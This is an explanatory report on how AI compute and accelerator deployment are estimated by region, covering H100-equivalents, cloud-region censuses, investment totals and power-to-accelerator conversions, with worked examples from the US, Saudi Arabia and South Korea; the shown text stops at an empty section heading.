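# Measuring AI compute and accelerator deployment by region

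## What is being measured when a region's AI compute is counted?

AI compute is the capacity to do the arithmetic needed to train and run AI models. Nearly all of it comes from accelerators, chips that companies such as Nvidia, Google, Amazon and Huawei design for that arithmetic. No country publishes a full count of the accelerators on its soil, so any total for a country, a group of countries or a state is an estimate. Two competent estimates for the same place can differ severalfold simply because their makers counted different things.

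Governments want to know how much AI compute they have so that they can plan. The OECD found in *A blueprint for building national compute capacity for artificial intelligence* (2023) that no country then had sufficient data on its own AI compute. Many had written national AI strategies without fully assessing whether they had the compute to carry them out. The OECD also wanted statisticians to separate AI compute from general-purpose computing, because a country can have plenty of ordinary servers and very few accelerators. Governments that restrict exports of accelerators also need to know how many have reached a rival anyway. Forecasters are interested because more capable models usually take more compute to train, and serving more users also takes more compute. The accelerators that a region's developers can access therefore limit what they can attempt.

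Much of the public measurement since 2023 comes from one research group, Epoch AI. Its *AI chips* page collects its open databases of accelerator sales and imports, and data on more than 180 accelerator models.

### From the chip to the data centre

An accelerator works as part of a server, a machine that also holds ordinary processors, memory and networking equipment. A cluster is a set of servers on a fast network that can work together on one job. A data centre is the building, or group of buildings, that houses, powers and cools the servers. Engineers distinguish its IT power, which feeds the computing equipment, from its facility power, which also includes cooling, electrical conversion losses and lighting. Converting either figure into a number of accelerators is a separate problem.

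Even the word "chip" is ambiguous. Nvidia's GB200 is a module that contains two B200 accelerators, and its GB200 NVL72 is a rack-sized server that contains 36 of those modules, or 72 accelerators. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data-centre database, industry sources that refer to, say, "50,000 GB200 NVL72 chips" usually mean 50,000 B200s. Reading the phrase as modules would give 100,000 accelerators, and reading it as racks would give 3.6 million.

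### Hosted, owned and used compute

Suppose a US cloud company installs 10,000 accelerators in Malaysia and rents all of them to a Chinese AI developer, whose engineers log in from Beijing. This compute can correctly be attributed to any of the three countries. Malaysia hosts it because the accelerators are there, the United States owns it because the cloud company has its headquarters there, and China uses it because the people running work on the accelerators are there. An analyst who compares Malaysia's hosted compute with China's used compute therefore counts the same 10,000 accelerators twice.

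Which figure to use depends on the purpose. A Malaysian official planning the electricity grid needs the hosted figure, and so does anyone asking which government could inspect or shut down the machines. The owned figure is more useful for working out who earns the rent and who decides which customers get capacity. Someone forecasting what Chinese developers can train needs the used figure, because a hosted total for China would leave out whatever they rent abroad.

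Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) treats ownership and use separately, with a dataset for each. Use is harder to observe, because a data centre is hard to hide but the contract under which a developer rents space in it is often secret. Epoch AI acknowledges that its researchers sometimes cannot tell who uses a site, or how much of it they use, even when they understand everything else about it.

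These definitions don't settle every case. A Chinese developer might rent through a subsidiary in Singapore, and a US company might lease its accelerators from an investment fund in another country, so an estimator has to decide whether to assign compute according to the contract or the parent company. "Use" refers to whoever runs the workload, so a student in Jakarta who asks a chatbot a question does not add to Indonesia's count.

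### Stages of a project and the installed base

A data centre passes through several stages, and a total can include or exclude each of them. A project is announced when a company states its plans, and under construction once work on the land or buildings has begun. Accelerators are delivered when they reach the country or the site, though they may still be in crates. They are installed once technicians have put them in racks and connected power and cooling, and operating only when they are running workloads. Large sites open in phases over months or years, so a single campus can be at several stages at once.

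Counting announced projects along with operating ones produces the largest and least reliable totals, because plans change. Microsoft, for example, paused construction of the second phase of its Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin in January 2025. Epoch AI lists a planned data centre only if construction has started and completion looks reasonably likely. It also assumes that accelerators go into service one quarter after they are sold.

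A three-month lag matters more for accelerators than for roads or power stations because the world is adding accelerators so quickly. Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026), estimate that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, add that growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence is not statistically significant and the apparent slowdown may reflect a lull between chip generations. At a steady 2.5-fold a year, capacity grows by about 26% in three months, so counting accelerators when they are sold gives a total about 26% higher than counting them once they are running.

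The doubling every nine months refers to additions (the new capacity in each period), not to the installed base (all the capacity in place at a given date). If a hypothetical region starts from nothing and adds the equivalent of 100,000 H100s (a widely used Nvidia accelerator) in its first year, 250,000 in its second and 625,000 in its third, its additions grow 2.5-fold each year. Its installed base goes from 100,000 to 350,000 to 975,000, growing 3.5-fold and then 2.8-fold. The base grows faster than the additions at first, but its growth rate slowly approaches theirs. The world figures for 2025 fit this pattern. Epoch AI estimates that the global stock of AI compute tripled during the year, while newly installed compute was 2.7 times that of 2024.

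Compute tripled during 2025, so even a perfect census taken that January would have covered only a third of the December total. Any regional figure therefore needs a date. Comparing one country's count from the spring with another's from the following winter can rank the two countries in the wrong order.

Accelerators also leave the installed base, when they fail or when their owners decide to use the electricity and floor space for newer ones. Owners seldom announce this, so estimators who work from sales usually assume a service life of three to six years and remove each year's purchases when that time is up. For example, Epoch AI's quarterly estimates add up to about 889,000 Nvidia H100s and closely related H200s sold in 2023. By the end of 2026, an estimator who assumes a three-year life will have removed all of them from the count, while one who assumes six years will still include them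 all. That difference is small compared with current production. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which produces Google's accelerators, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

If worldwide additions grow 2.5-fold a year, accelerators more than three years old make up only about 6% of all the computing power ever installed, so the assumed service life barely affects the world total. It has a large effect on the total for a slow-growing region. If a country has added the same amount every year for six years, assuming a six-year life gives it twice as much compute as assuming a three-year life. Export controls or a shortage of electricity could keep a country's additions roughly constant. Second-hand sales also complicate the count, because an accelerator that one owner retires may be used again in another country.

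### The H100-equivalent

Accelerators differ so much in speed that counting them is a poor measure of compute. The usual remedy is to convert each accelerator into the number of H100s with the same peak speed. Speed is measured in FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations a chip can perform per second at a given precision, which is the number of bits used to store each number. Numbers with fewer bits are less exact but faster to process. SemiAnalysis' *Chip Specifications* lists the H100 at 989 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion with 8-bit numbers.

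Epoch AI uses the 8-bit figure. To find the H100-equivalents (H100e) in a region, multiply the number of accelerators of each type by that type's dense 8-bit FLOP/s, add up the results, and divide:

H100e = total dense 8-bit FLOP/s ÷ 1.979e15

Specifying "dense" prevents a common error. Nvidia's data sheet for the H100 gives 3.958e15, exactly twice the dense figure, because it assumes sparsity, a technique in which the chip skips part of the arithmetic when enough of the numbers are zeros in a regular pattern. Most AI work does not meet that condition, so Epoch AI halves the data-sheet figure. An analyst who halves it for the H100 but forgets to for another Nvidia chip gives that chip double its proper weight.

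Dividing Epoch AI's estimates of computing power by its estimates of units sold gives the weight of each type of accelerator:

| Accelerator | Designer | H100e per chip |
|---|---|---|
| MI300X | AMD | 1.32 |
| H100 and H200 | Nvidia | 1.00 |
| H800 | Nvidia | 1.00 |
| TPU v6e | Google | 0.93 |
| Ascend 910C | Huawei | 0.77 |
| Trainium2 | Amazon | 0.67 |
| Ascend 910B | Huawei | 0.35 |
| A100 | Nvidia | 0.32 |
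| TPU v5e | Google | 0.20 |
| H20 | Nvidia | 0.15 |
| TPU v4 | Google | 0.14 |

The Huawei weights are less certain than the others because Epoch AI is unsure of the chips' average specifications. The conversion is still clearly useful, because chips differ widely in computing power. Epoch AI estimates that in the first quarter of 2024 Google acquired about 416,000 of its TPU v5e accelerators, while Nvidia sold about 551,000 H100s and H200s. Google's chips were three quarters as numerous as Nvidia's but together had 15% of the computing power.

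A chip's weight depends on the precision at which it is compared. Google's TPU v4 runs at 275 trillion operations a second with either 8-bit or 16-bit numbers, while an H100 is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. A TPU v4 therefore counts as 0.14 of an H100 at 8 bits and 0.28 at 16. The total for a region that had only TPU v4s would double if the analyst switched from 8 bits to 16. Epoch AI chose 8 bits because it believes that most training runs for the leading models use 8-bit numbers. It thinks 4-bit numbers are more likely for inference, the running of a finished model.

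The unit also measures theoretical peak arithmetic speed, so an idle accelerator counts as much as one in constant use. It leaves out other properties that affect how useful a chip is. The H100, H800 and H200 all have a weight of exactly one, although Nvidia built the H800 for China with slower links to neighbouring chips, which makes it less useful in a big cluster, and gave the H200 faster memory than the H100.

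### When the unit changes the answer

The H20 shows how much the choice of measure can change a regional total. Nvidia designed it for Chinese customers after the United States restricted exports of faster chips, giving it slower arithmetic but keeping its memory fast. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold 139,117 H20s in the first quarter of 2024, equal to 20,807 H100e by arithmetic speed. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its own memory, is 3.35 terabytes a second for the H100 and about 4 for the H20. Measured by bandwidth, the same shipment equals about 166,000 H100s, eight times as many.

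Bandwidth matters because a language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for every token the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory again. This phase, called decode, follows prefill, in which the model processes the whole prompt at once and the work is mostly arithmetic. A model with 13 billion parameters at 16 bits each takes up 26 gigabytes, which an H100 reads in about 7.8 milliseconds and an H20 in about 6.5. If the chip is serving 16 requests together, the arithmetic for one decode step takes at best about 0.4 milliseconds on the H100 and 2.8 on the H20. The reading and the arithmetic overlap, so the reading, which is slower on both chips, determines how long each step takes, and most of the H100's extra arithmetic speed goes unused during decode.

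A test reported on besthub.dev used such a model, Llama2-13B, with 16 requests at a time. The H20 ran 1.1 times as fast as the H100 on average across three lengths of prompt and answer, although users waited longer for the first word. This is weak evidence because it covers only one small, old model on single chips, but it agrees with the calculation. A country with mostly H20s may be poorly equipped to train large models but still able to serve existing ones fairly well, a difference that a total in H100e doesn't show.

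Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, modelled the cost and speed of serving a language model under limits on arithmetic, memory bandwidth, network bandwidth and latency (the delay before data arrives). FLOP/s covers only the arithmetic, so it leaves out the network and latency limits as well as the memory limit.

In November 2026 Epoch AI published Jason Li's *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (2026), which tries to correct the unit by adding memory and communication between chips to the comparison. Its Inference Performance Index estimates how much agentic work, in which a model carries out a long task in many steps, each chip could serve. It expresses that capacity in equivalents of a newer Nvidia accelerator, the GB300. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) summarises the results. A GB300 has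 2.5 times the 8-bit FLOP/s of an H100 but roughly 25 times its inference capacity on this work. Part of the gap comes from how the chips are connected. In groups of 72, they have about 1.9 times the capacity per chip that the same generation of silicon has in groups of eight.

A region with 250,000 H100s and a region with 100,000 GB300s have equal H100e totals, but on the index the second has ten times the capacity of the first. Growth rates also depend on the measure. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* combined the index with chip sales data and found that the world's capacity for agentic inference had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute had grown 2.6-fold. A region that can buy only older accelerators may therefore be falling behind in agentic inference much faster than its H100e total suggests.

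The index also has limits, because it is the output of a model and depends on the workload that the model assumes. No chip has a single serving capacity, because an operator can trade the number of users against the speed each one gets. Nexithon Technologies cites a test of Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 system, which produced about 49,000 tokens a second in total when handling 1,536 requests at once, but only 32 for each user. With five requests, each user got 161 tokens a second and the total fell to about 800. An inference index also does not measure a region's ability to train models, for which H100e is probably still the better guide.

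The index is also hard to apply to a region, because an estimator needs to know which accelerators are there and how their owners have connected them. For most regions the evidence is too coarse to show this, and estimators often have to infer even the type of chip. H100e requires only the type and number of chips, so it remains the usual unit for regional totals.

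## What can data-centre counts and investment totals tell us?

Few owners publish the type and number of their accelerators, so many comparisons of countries use figures that are easier to find, such as the number of data centres in each country or the amount companies have promised to spend there. Neither figure measures compute directly, but each can answer a narrower question.

### Counting data centres

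A count of data centres gives every site the same weight. State of AI Report's *Compute Index Sources*, which documents a public list of AI clusters, includes a site in Manitoba, Canada, that went live in May 2026 with 504 Nvidia B200 accelerators. It also includes SpaceX's Colossus 2, a US campus that had 550,000 accelerators in September 2026, according to Elon Musk. Each site adds one to its country's count, although the US site has about 1,100 times as many accelerators.

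Many other data centres have no AI accelerators. In October 2023 the United Arab Emirates had three cloud regions, each a cluster of data centres. Customers could not rent any of the five Nvidia accelerators that *Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024) searched for in those regions.

The number of data centres depends on how the counter defines one. Stargate Abilene, a Texas campus where OpenAI rents accelerators from Oracle, has eight buildings, so it can count as one data centre or eight. Epoch AI estimates that each building has about 147 megawatts (MW) of facility power, more than many entire data centres.

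### Counting the places where accelerators are for rent

A better approach is to count cloud regions by the accelerators they offer. Lehdonvirta and colleagues, mostly at Oxford, went through the websites and customer interfaces of six large cloud providers, listed every cloud region, and recorded which of the five Nvidia accelerators customers could rent in each. The OECD built on their census in a working paper, *Measuring domestic public cloud compute availability for artificial intelligence* (2025), and has since automated the work.

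In the automated version, a program queries each provider's programming interface, which customers' software uses to order machines. The program retrieves the provider's cloud regions and the availability zones inside them, then the machine types offered in each zone and the accelerator, if any, in each type.

The OECD sorts accelerators into four tiers. Tier 1 accelerators, such as the A100, the H100 and Amazon's Trainium2, can train AI models, fine-tune them (adapt a finished model with further training) and run them. Tier 2 accelerators, such as Nvidia's older V100, can fine-tune and run models, and Tier 3 accelerators, such as Nvidia's small T4, can only run them. Tier 4 accelerators are not useful for AI. Each zone takes the tier of the best accelerator it offers, so a zone that rents out both T4s and H100s is in Tier 1. Zones with no accelerators form a separate category. The OECD then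 counts each country's zones by tier.

Results from the October 2023 census, which counted whole cloud regions, show why the type of accelerator matters:

| Place | Cloud regions | With any of the five accelerators | With A100s | With H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 36 | 27 | 9 | 0 |
| European Union | 34 | 11 | 8 | 1 |
| United States | 27 | 22 | 18 | 8 |
| Singapore | 6 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| South Korea | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
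| United Arab Emirates | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Saudi Arabia | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

China had the most regions overall, and it still led the United States by 27 to 22 among regions with any of the five accelerators. But most of those Chinese regions had nothing newer than the V100, which dates from 2017. The United States had twice as many regions with A100s as China, and eight of the world's nine regions with H100s. The census left out cloud companies' own accelerators, such as Google's TPUs, so a place with a zero in the table may still have had AI compute.

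*AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) extended the census to nine providers with about 70% of the world market: Amazon, Google and Microsoft from the United States, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent from China, and Exoscale, Hetzner and OVHcloud from Europe. According to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, the census found 225 cloud regions, of which 132, in 33 countries, had accelerators. Twenty-four of these countries had accelerators suitable for training, and the other nine had accelerators suitable only for inference. The United States had 26 regions with accelerators, China 22 and the EU 27.

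Those figures do not show that the EU has more AI compute than the United States. The largest European machine in operation on the State of AI list is JUPITER, a German supercomputer with 23,536 accelerators, and Colossus 2 has 23 times as many. The census excludes both because neither belongs to one of the nine cloud providers.

Changes over time are also hard to interpret. In October 2023, 17 countries and territories had regions with A100s or H100s. The rise to 24 probably reflects a real spread of training hardware, but some of it may come from the three extra providers. South America's count fell, from at least Argentina, Chile and Peru, which each had a region with V100s in 2023, to only Brazil with any AI compute in the public cloud by 2025. The providers may have removed the machines or stopped offering them, or the researchers may have changed which chips qualify.

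The automated version's figures are, again, not directly comparable with earlier ones. It adds Baidu and drops Huawei, Hetzner and OVHcloud, so it now covers Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and Exoscale. The OECD plans to add Huawei, Oracle and CoreWeave, a US company that specialises in renting out accelerators. The new version also counts availability zones instead of cloud regions, so a country with one region of three zones now scores three instead of one.

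The method is a good measure of whether customers can rent accelerators locally. A start-up or university that can't afford its own cluster can use it to find out whether training hardware is for rent in its own country, where network delays are short and local law applies. The data come directly from the providers and cost little to collect, and anyone can check them. In *The geography of AI compute*, the OECD gives similar reasons for the approach and says its main limitation is that it shows which types of chip are available at each location but not how many.

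Providers keep the number of accelerators secret, so better software would not solve this. Lehdonvirta and colleagues interviewed ten experts, three of them from large cloud companies, and none could or would give a number. They did say that some regions have so few accelerators that only a limited number of customers can use them. The tiers are too broad to help, since Tier 1 ranges from Google's TPU v5e, at 0.20 H100e, to AMD's MI300X, at 1.32. A zone with 100 TPU v5es, equivalent to 20 H100s, and a zone with 100,000 MI300Xs, equivalent to 132,000 H100s, would each count as one Tier 1 zone.

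The experts thought that including the number of accelerators would widen the gaps in the census, because US regions probably have more of any given accelerator than regions elsewhere. This is a fair defence of the broad pattern, but it doesn't help with close comparisons, such as the EU's 27 regions against the 26 in the United States. Those require other evidence, such as records of what the providers have bought.

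### Why investment totals mislead

Unlike a count of sites, investment totals reflect size, since a larger data centre costs more. But announced totals combine spending on accelerators with many other expenses. In October 2026 Bloomberg added up the commitments of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the total covers data centres, leases and energy.

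The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (2026), split the total into $1.3 trillion in future lease payments and $1.9 trillion in other purchases. Meta accounts for more than $800 billion, nearly half of it for data-centre leases that have not yet begun, some with payments spread over 30 years. If all those leases ran for 30 years in equal instalments, Meta would pay about $13 billion a year for them. The total also includes consumer hardware at Meta and content licences at Alphabet and Amazon, which add no compute.

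Comparing two such totals can exaggerate growth when they cover different companies. Bloomberg's July total was nearly $2.4 trillion, but it covered only four companies, as the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 reported in *美国四大科技巨头竞逐AI，支出承诺总计超2万亿美元*. The October total also included Oracle, which accounts for part of the increase.

An investment total can also include the same site several times. At Abilene, Crusoe constructs the buildings and leases them out, Oracle buys the accelerators, and OpenAI pays Oracle to use them. An analyst who adds Crusoe's construction budget, Oracle's equipment spending and OpenAI's rental contract counts the same compute more than once, because OpenAI's payments cover the buildings and the equipment.

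Announcing a deal in stages can also inflate investment totals. In January 2026 Saudi Arabia's National Infrastructure Fund (Infra) announced a non-binding framework worth up to $1.2 billion with Humain, the kingdom's state-backed AI company. In November they signed two loans worth up to $667 million. Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026) explains that the loans turn just over half of the framework into binding agreements. Adding the two headline figures gives nearly $1.9 billion, but the most on offer is still $1.2 billion.

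Totals by company also don't show where the money is spent. All five companies in Bloomberg's count have their headquarters in the United States, so a ranking by the investor's nationality would assign the full $3 trillion there, wherever the accelerators are installed. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, for instance, plans to invest $5.3 billion in a cloud region in Saudi Arabia. According to ServerNews' *Саудовскую Аравию превращают в крупный ИИ-хаб* (2026), AWS announced the region in March 2024 and expected to open it in December 2026, so counting the investment towards Saudi Arabia's compute when it was announced would have been almost three years too early.

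### From dollars to accelerators

An analyst who knows what an investment total covers can roughly convert it into a number of accelerators. In Epoch AI's cost model, a data centre with one gigawatt (GW, or 1,000 MW) of IT power costs $38 billion, of which $26 billion is for servers and networking equipment and $12 billion is for buildings, land and utility works. A gigawatt of facility power costs less, typically about $30 billion, because some of that power never reaches the servers.

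Take the $3 billion campus that AirTrunk, a data-centre developer, has agreed to build in Saudi Arabia, according to Nexithon Technologies. To get from power to accelerators, the calculation also needs the power used per accelerator. Humain provides a local figure. As reported in EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026), it estimates that an 84 MW expansion will hold about 27,000 accelerators, or one for every 3.1 kilowatts. If the $3 billion covers everything, including the accelerators:

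$3 billion ÷ $38 billion per GW = 79 MW, or about 25,000 accelerators

But developers like AirTrunk often build for tenants who bring their own servers. If the $3 billion covers only construction:

$3 billion ÷ $12 billion per GW = 250 MW, or about 80,000 accelerators

The same announced sum therefore implies two possible totals, one more than three times the other, depending on who pays for the equipment. If the tenants pay, they would need to spend about $6.5 billion themselves, which might be announced separately.

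The construction part of the model agrees fairly well with a recent Saudi tender. MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026) puts the engineering and construction work at about $1 billion, or $10 billion per gigawatt. Epoch AI's estimate of $12 billion per gigawatt also includes land. Equipment costs probably vary more. Epoch AI uses the same cost per watt for every type of chip and every opening date, but acknowledges that real costs depend on the hardware, the price the buyer negotiates, local wages and tax breaks.

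One of Infra's two loans to Humain shows how the model can underestimate capacity when only the dollar figure is known. The loan provides up to $293 million for accelerators and their installation, and covers about 25 MW of IT power. At Epoch AI's $26 million per megawatt, the model would have estimated 11 MW. The loan works out to $11.7 million per megawatt, less than half of Epoch AI's figure. Humain may be getting its equipment unusually cheaply, but more likely the loan pays for only part of it. Humain has other funding, including about $2.6 billion in cash that Saudi Aramco, the national oil company, is putting into it during 2026.

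### Announced and delivered accelerators

Some announcements give a number of accelerators, so no conversion is necessary, but many of those accelerators may be years from deployment. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), the list that includes Colossus 2 and the Manitoba site, separates Nvidia accelerators into deployed, installing and announced, and assigns them to their owner or operator. In July 2026, it listed 100,128 deployed GB200 and GB300 accelerators, 308,640 that owners were installing, and 1.66 million that had only been announced. Just under 5% of the total was deployed.

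That 5% soon went out of date. By October the index listed 550,000 deployed accelerators at Colossus 2 alone, more than five times the July figure for all sites. Part of the jump came from a delay in the data. The July edition listed about 110,000 accelerators at Colossus 2, all as installing, although SpaceX's June prospectus had already reported 220,000 online. An entry can also return to an earlier stage. The July edition listed 13,800 accelerators belonging to the French developer Mistral as live, but the October edition moved them back to installing because no confirmation had been found that they were operating.

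The index also has large gaps because it includes no estimate where an owner has not disclosed a number. This leaves out much of what the biggest cloud companies rent to customers. In July it listed 460,904 deployed accelerators of the H100's generation, about half as many as Epoch AI estimates Nvidia sold in 2023 alone. The sum of a country's deployed entries is therefore a minimum.

Humain's announced total of up to 600,000 accelerators is one of the largest in the index. The first phase is 18,000, but the index cites no evidence that they have arrived. Evertiq's *AMD Instinct AI infrastructure goes live in Saudi Arabia* (2026) reports that a group of AMD MI355X chips at Humain was serving customers by September 2026. The 84 MW expansion that Humain announced in October would add about 27,000 Nvidia accelerators, with the first due in the last quarter of 2026 and others in 2027. If the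 expansion is separate from the first phase, Humain has specific plans for 45,000 Nvidia accelerators, or 7.5% of the 600,000.

The November loans cover even fewer accelerators. One finances 25 MW, enough for about 8,000 at Humain's own ratio of power to accelerators, and these may be among the 27,000 already announced. The other, of up to $373 million, pays for substations, power lines and grid connections for up to 1 GW of future IT power. It doesn't pay for any accelerators, but an analyst who converted that gigawatt at the same ratio would add about 320,000 to Saudi Arabia's total.

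South Korea's figures are easier to check because the government is buying some of the accelerators. In October 2025 Nvidia promised the country 260,000 accelerators, with 50,000 each for the government, Samsung, SK Group and Hyundai, and 60,000 for Naver Cloud. *Gov't says Nvidia's Korea pledges remain intact despite Jensen Huang's exit* (Nam, 2026) reports the science minister's statement in November 2026 that the government had secured computing capacity equivalent to about 21,000 B200s. He expected the rest of its 50,000 by early 2027.

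Accelerators described as "secured" have not necessarily been delivered. A few days earlier, the vice minister had said that 10,000 accelerators from a 2025 supplementary budget had arrived and were in use, according to CNA's *South Korea says Nvidia issues won't affect contracted GPU supplies* (2026). Telecompaper's *Half of South Korea's government-backed GPUs remain unused* gives the exact number as 10,104 (7,848 B200s and 2,256 H200s) and the share in use in September as 51.8%. The State of AI list supports the delivery figure. It includes 8,160 B200s that the government bought and the Korean companies NHN Cloud and Kakao operate, which is within 4% of Telecompaper's B200 count.

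By late 2026, the government had received about a fifth of its 50,000 accelerators, or about 4% of the 260,000 for the whole country. About a tenth of the 50,000 were in use in September. Accelerators that had been received but were idle still count as part of the installed base.

The true national share is higher, because companies have also bought accelerators for themselves. The State of AI list includes 4,000 B200s at Naver Cloud, more than 1,000 at SK Telecom and about 1,500 for NHN Cloud's own use. Other companies may have undisclosed accelerators. Even if all 260,000 chips were delivered, their total compute would be uncertain, because some are Nvidia RTX PRO 6000s, which are less powerful than the B200.

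The minister says the Korean plan is on schedule, and none of this means that it is failing. But it would be a mistake to enter 260,000 for South Korea in a table of compute for 2026. Some of the pledge may also be less firm than it looked. Jensen Huang, who made it as Nvidia's chief executive, resigned in November 2026. Nvidia then told the government that it would still supply all 260,000, but Nam reports that people in the industry want to know which of its commitments are backed by written contracts.

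### What the proxies are good for

Announcements and spending plans provide evidence earlier than sales or customs records. Power lines and substations take years to build, so Humain's grid loan is a sign of where it intends to put accelerators it has not yet ordered. Announcements also show how governments' priorities are changing. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, a tracker of government-backed AI projects from the US think tank CNAS, counted more new infrastructure projects in the first three months of 2026 than in all of 2024. This is good evidence that governments want their own compute, however many of the projects they complete.

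Investment figures are more reliable for shares than for totals. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* used investment value as a stand-in for compute across 775 data-centre projects outside the United States, and estimated that US companies operate 48% of them by value. If every operator gets half as much compute per dollar as an analyst assumes, the estimated total will be twice the true figure, but the 48% won't change. It would be wrong as a share of compute if US companies spent more of each dollar on accelerators, rather than ordinary servers, than other operators did. The study calls its result an approximation and an initial estimate.

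Cloud listings are better evidence than investment totals of whether local users can get access to accelerators. Stargate UAE, an OpenAI project in the United Arab Emirates, was installing 35,000 accelerators in October 2026, but if OpenAI takes all of them, a local university will have no more to rent than before. A new Tier 1 zone from a large cloud provider would give the university more to rent, even if the zone held only a few hundred accelerators. A ministry can use the OECD data as they are to find out whether its researchers can get training hardware in their own country. To estimate how much compute an announced campus will add, it can start with the announcement, then use satellite images and building permits to check whether construction has followed.

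## How well can power capacity be turned into a number of accelerators?

Operators that keep their accelerator numbers secret often reveal a site's power capacity, because they need permits and an electricity supply to build the site. That capacity limits how many accelerators the site can run. Converting megawatts into accelerators is simple arithmetic, but the result can change severalfold depending on what the megawatts measure and which accelerators they power.

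### What a quoted megawatt measures

A quoted power figure may refer to a site's grid connection, its facility power or its IT power. xAI's Colossus 1 campus in Memphis, Tennessee, which opened in 2024, was receiving 150 MW from the grid in May 2025 and had requested another 150 MW, according to a utility document cited by the energy data company Cleanview. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders et al., 2025) estimates that the site's 200,000 accelerators already needed about 300 MW in March 2025. xAI had also brought in mobile generators, so an estimate based on the grid connection alone would have missed about half of the accelerators.

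In April 2026, an analyst could have accurately quoted 200 MW, 300 MW, 360 MW or 1.2 GW for the Stargate Abilene site in Texas. Cleanview reports that the first 200 MW phase went live in September 2025, and that permit documents list on-site gas turbines with an initial capacity of 360 MW. A post by Oracle in April 2026 implied that the site still had only 200 MW in operation. Epoch AI's *Changelog*, a record of corrections to its data-centre database, treats this as equal to about 300 MW of facility power. The eight buildings together will have about 1.2 GW.

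Some of a site's power may also go to ordinary servers. In the same month, Epoch AI removed five data centres from its entry for Prometheus, a Meta project in Ohio, after an industry expert said they were not the ones Meta had retrofitted for AI.

Capacity is also higher than average consumption. Epoch AI puts the average draw of large AI data centres at 60–80% of capacity, because of idle time and maintenance. A 100 MW site that averages 70 MW uses about 613 gigawatt-hours a year. Dividing that total by the 8,760 hours in a year gives 70 MW, and an analyst who treats this as the site's capacity will undercount its accelerators by 30%.

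### The calculation for a 100 MW site

Starting from facility power, the conversion has three steps:

IT power = facility power ÷ peak PUE

Accelerators = IT power ÷ (rated power per accelerator × overhead)

H100e = accelerators × H100e per accelerator

Peak PUE is the ratio of facility power to IT power at full capacity. It is slightly higher than the yearly average that companies usually publish, because cooling systems use the most power on hot days. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for hyperscalers and 1.4 for other operators unless it has better evidence. Google's average for 2025 was 1.09, and using that instead of 1.2 would overestimate the IT power of a Google site by 10%.

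The overhead in the second step covers the processors, memory and networking equipment that support the accelerators. Pilz and colleagues multiply an accelerator's rated power by 2.03, a factor they take from the specifications of an Nvidia H100 server. An H100 has a rated power of 700 watts, so each one needs about 1.42 kilowatts (kW) of IT power. Epoch AI calculates a factor of 1.74 for the newer GB200 NVL72 server, whose accelerators each have a rated power of about 1.2 kW and so need 2.09 kW of IT power.

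Suppose a hyperscaler has a site with 100 MW of facility power. At a peak PUE of 1.2, this leaves 83.3 MW of IT power. The third step counts each GB200-generation accelerator as 2.5 H100e.

| What the IT power feeds | Accelerators | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Only H100s | 59,000 | 59,000 |
| Only GB200-generation accelerators | 40,000 | 100,000 |
| 30% GB200-generation accelerators, 70% ordinary computing | 12,000 | 30,000 |
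| 30% H100s, 70% ordinary computing | 18,000 | 18,000 |

The highest H100e total is more than five times the lowest. The site with only GB200-generation accelerators has a third fewer accelerators than the H100 site but 1.7 times the compute.

The range widens further if the analyst is unsure what the 100 MW refers to. If it is IT power and all of it feeds GB200-generation accelerators, the total rises to about 120,000 H100e. If it is facility power at a site with a peak PUE of 1.4, and H100s make up 30% of the load, the total falls to about 15,000, an eighth as many.

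Five of Epoch AI's pages on individual sites, *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, *Colossus 2*, *Google Omaha*, *Colossus 1* and *Huawei Horinger*, estimate both IT power and compute. Dividing one by the other gives the conversion rate at each site:

| Site | Main accelerators | IT power (MW) | H100e | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate Abilene | Nvidia GB200 generation | 824 | 1,019,000 | 1,237 |
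| Colossus 2 | Nvidia B200 and B300 | 946 | 1,112,000 | 1,175 |
| Google Omaha | Google TPUs, v5e to v7 | 237 | 199,000 | 840 |
| Colossus 1 | Nvidia H100, H200 and B200 | 340 | 276,000 | 812 |
| Huawei Horinger | Huawei Ascend 910C | 170 | 81,000 | 476 |

Epoch AI often estimates a site's accelerators from its power, so these rates are not independent measurements. They still show how much the type of accelerator matters. A megawatt at Abilene supports 2.6 times as much compute as a megawatt at Horinger, so comparing US and Chinese power capacity would make China's compute look larger than it is.

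The rate also changes over time. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for IT power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, while the record for compute has doubled every seven months. If both trends hold, compute per megawatt at the largest sites will grow by a factor of about 1.4 a year. An analyst who applied a two-year-old rate to a new site would estimate about half its compute.

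### Finding and measuring a site

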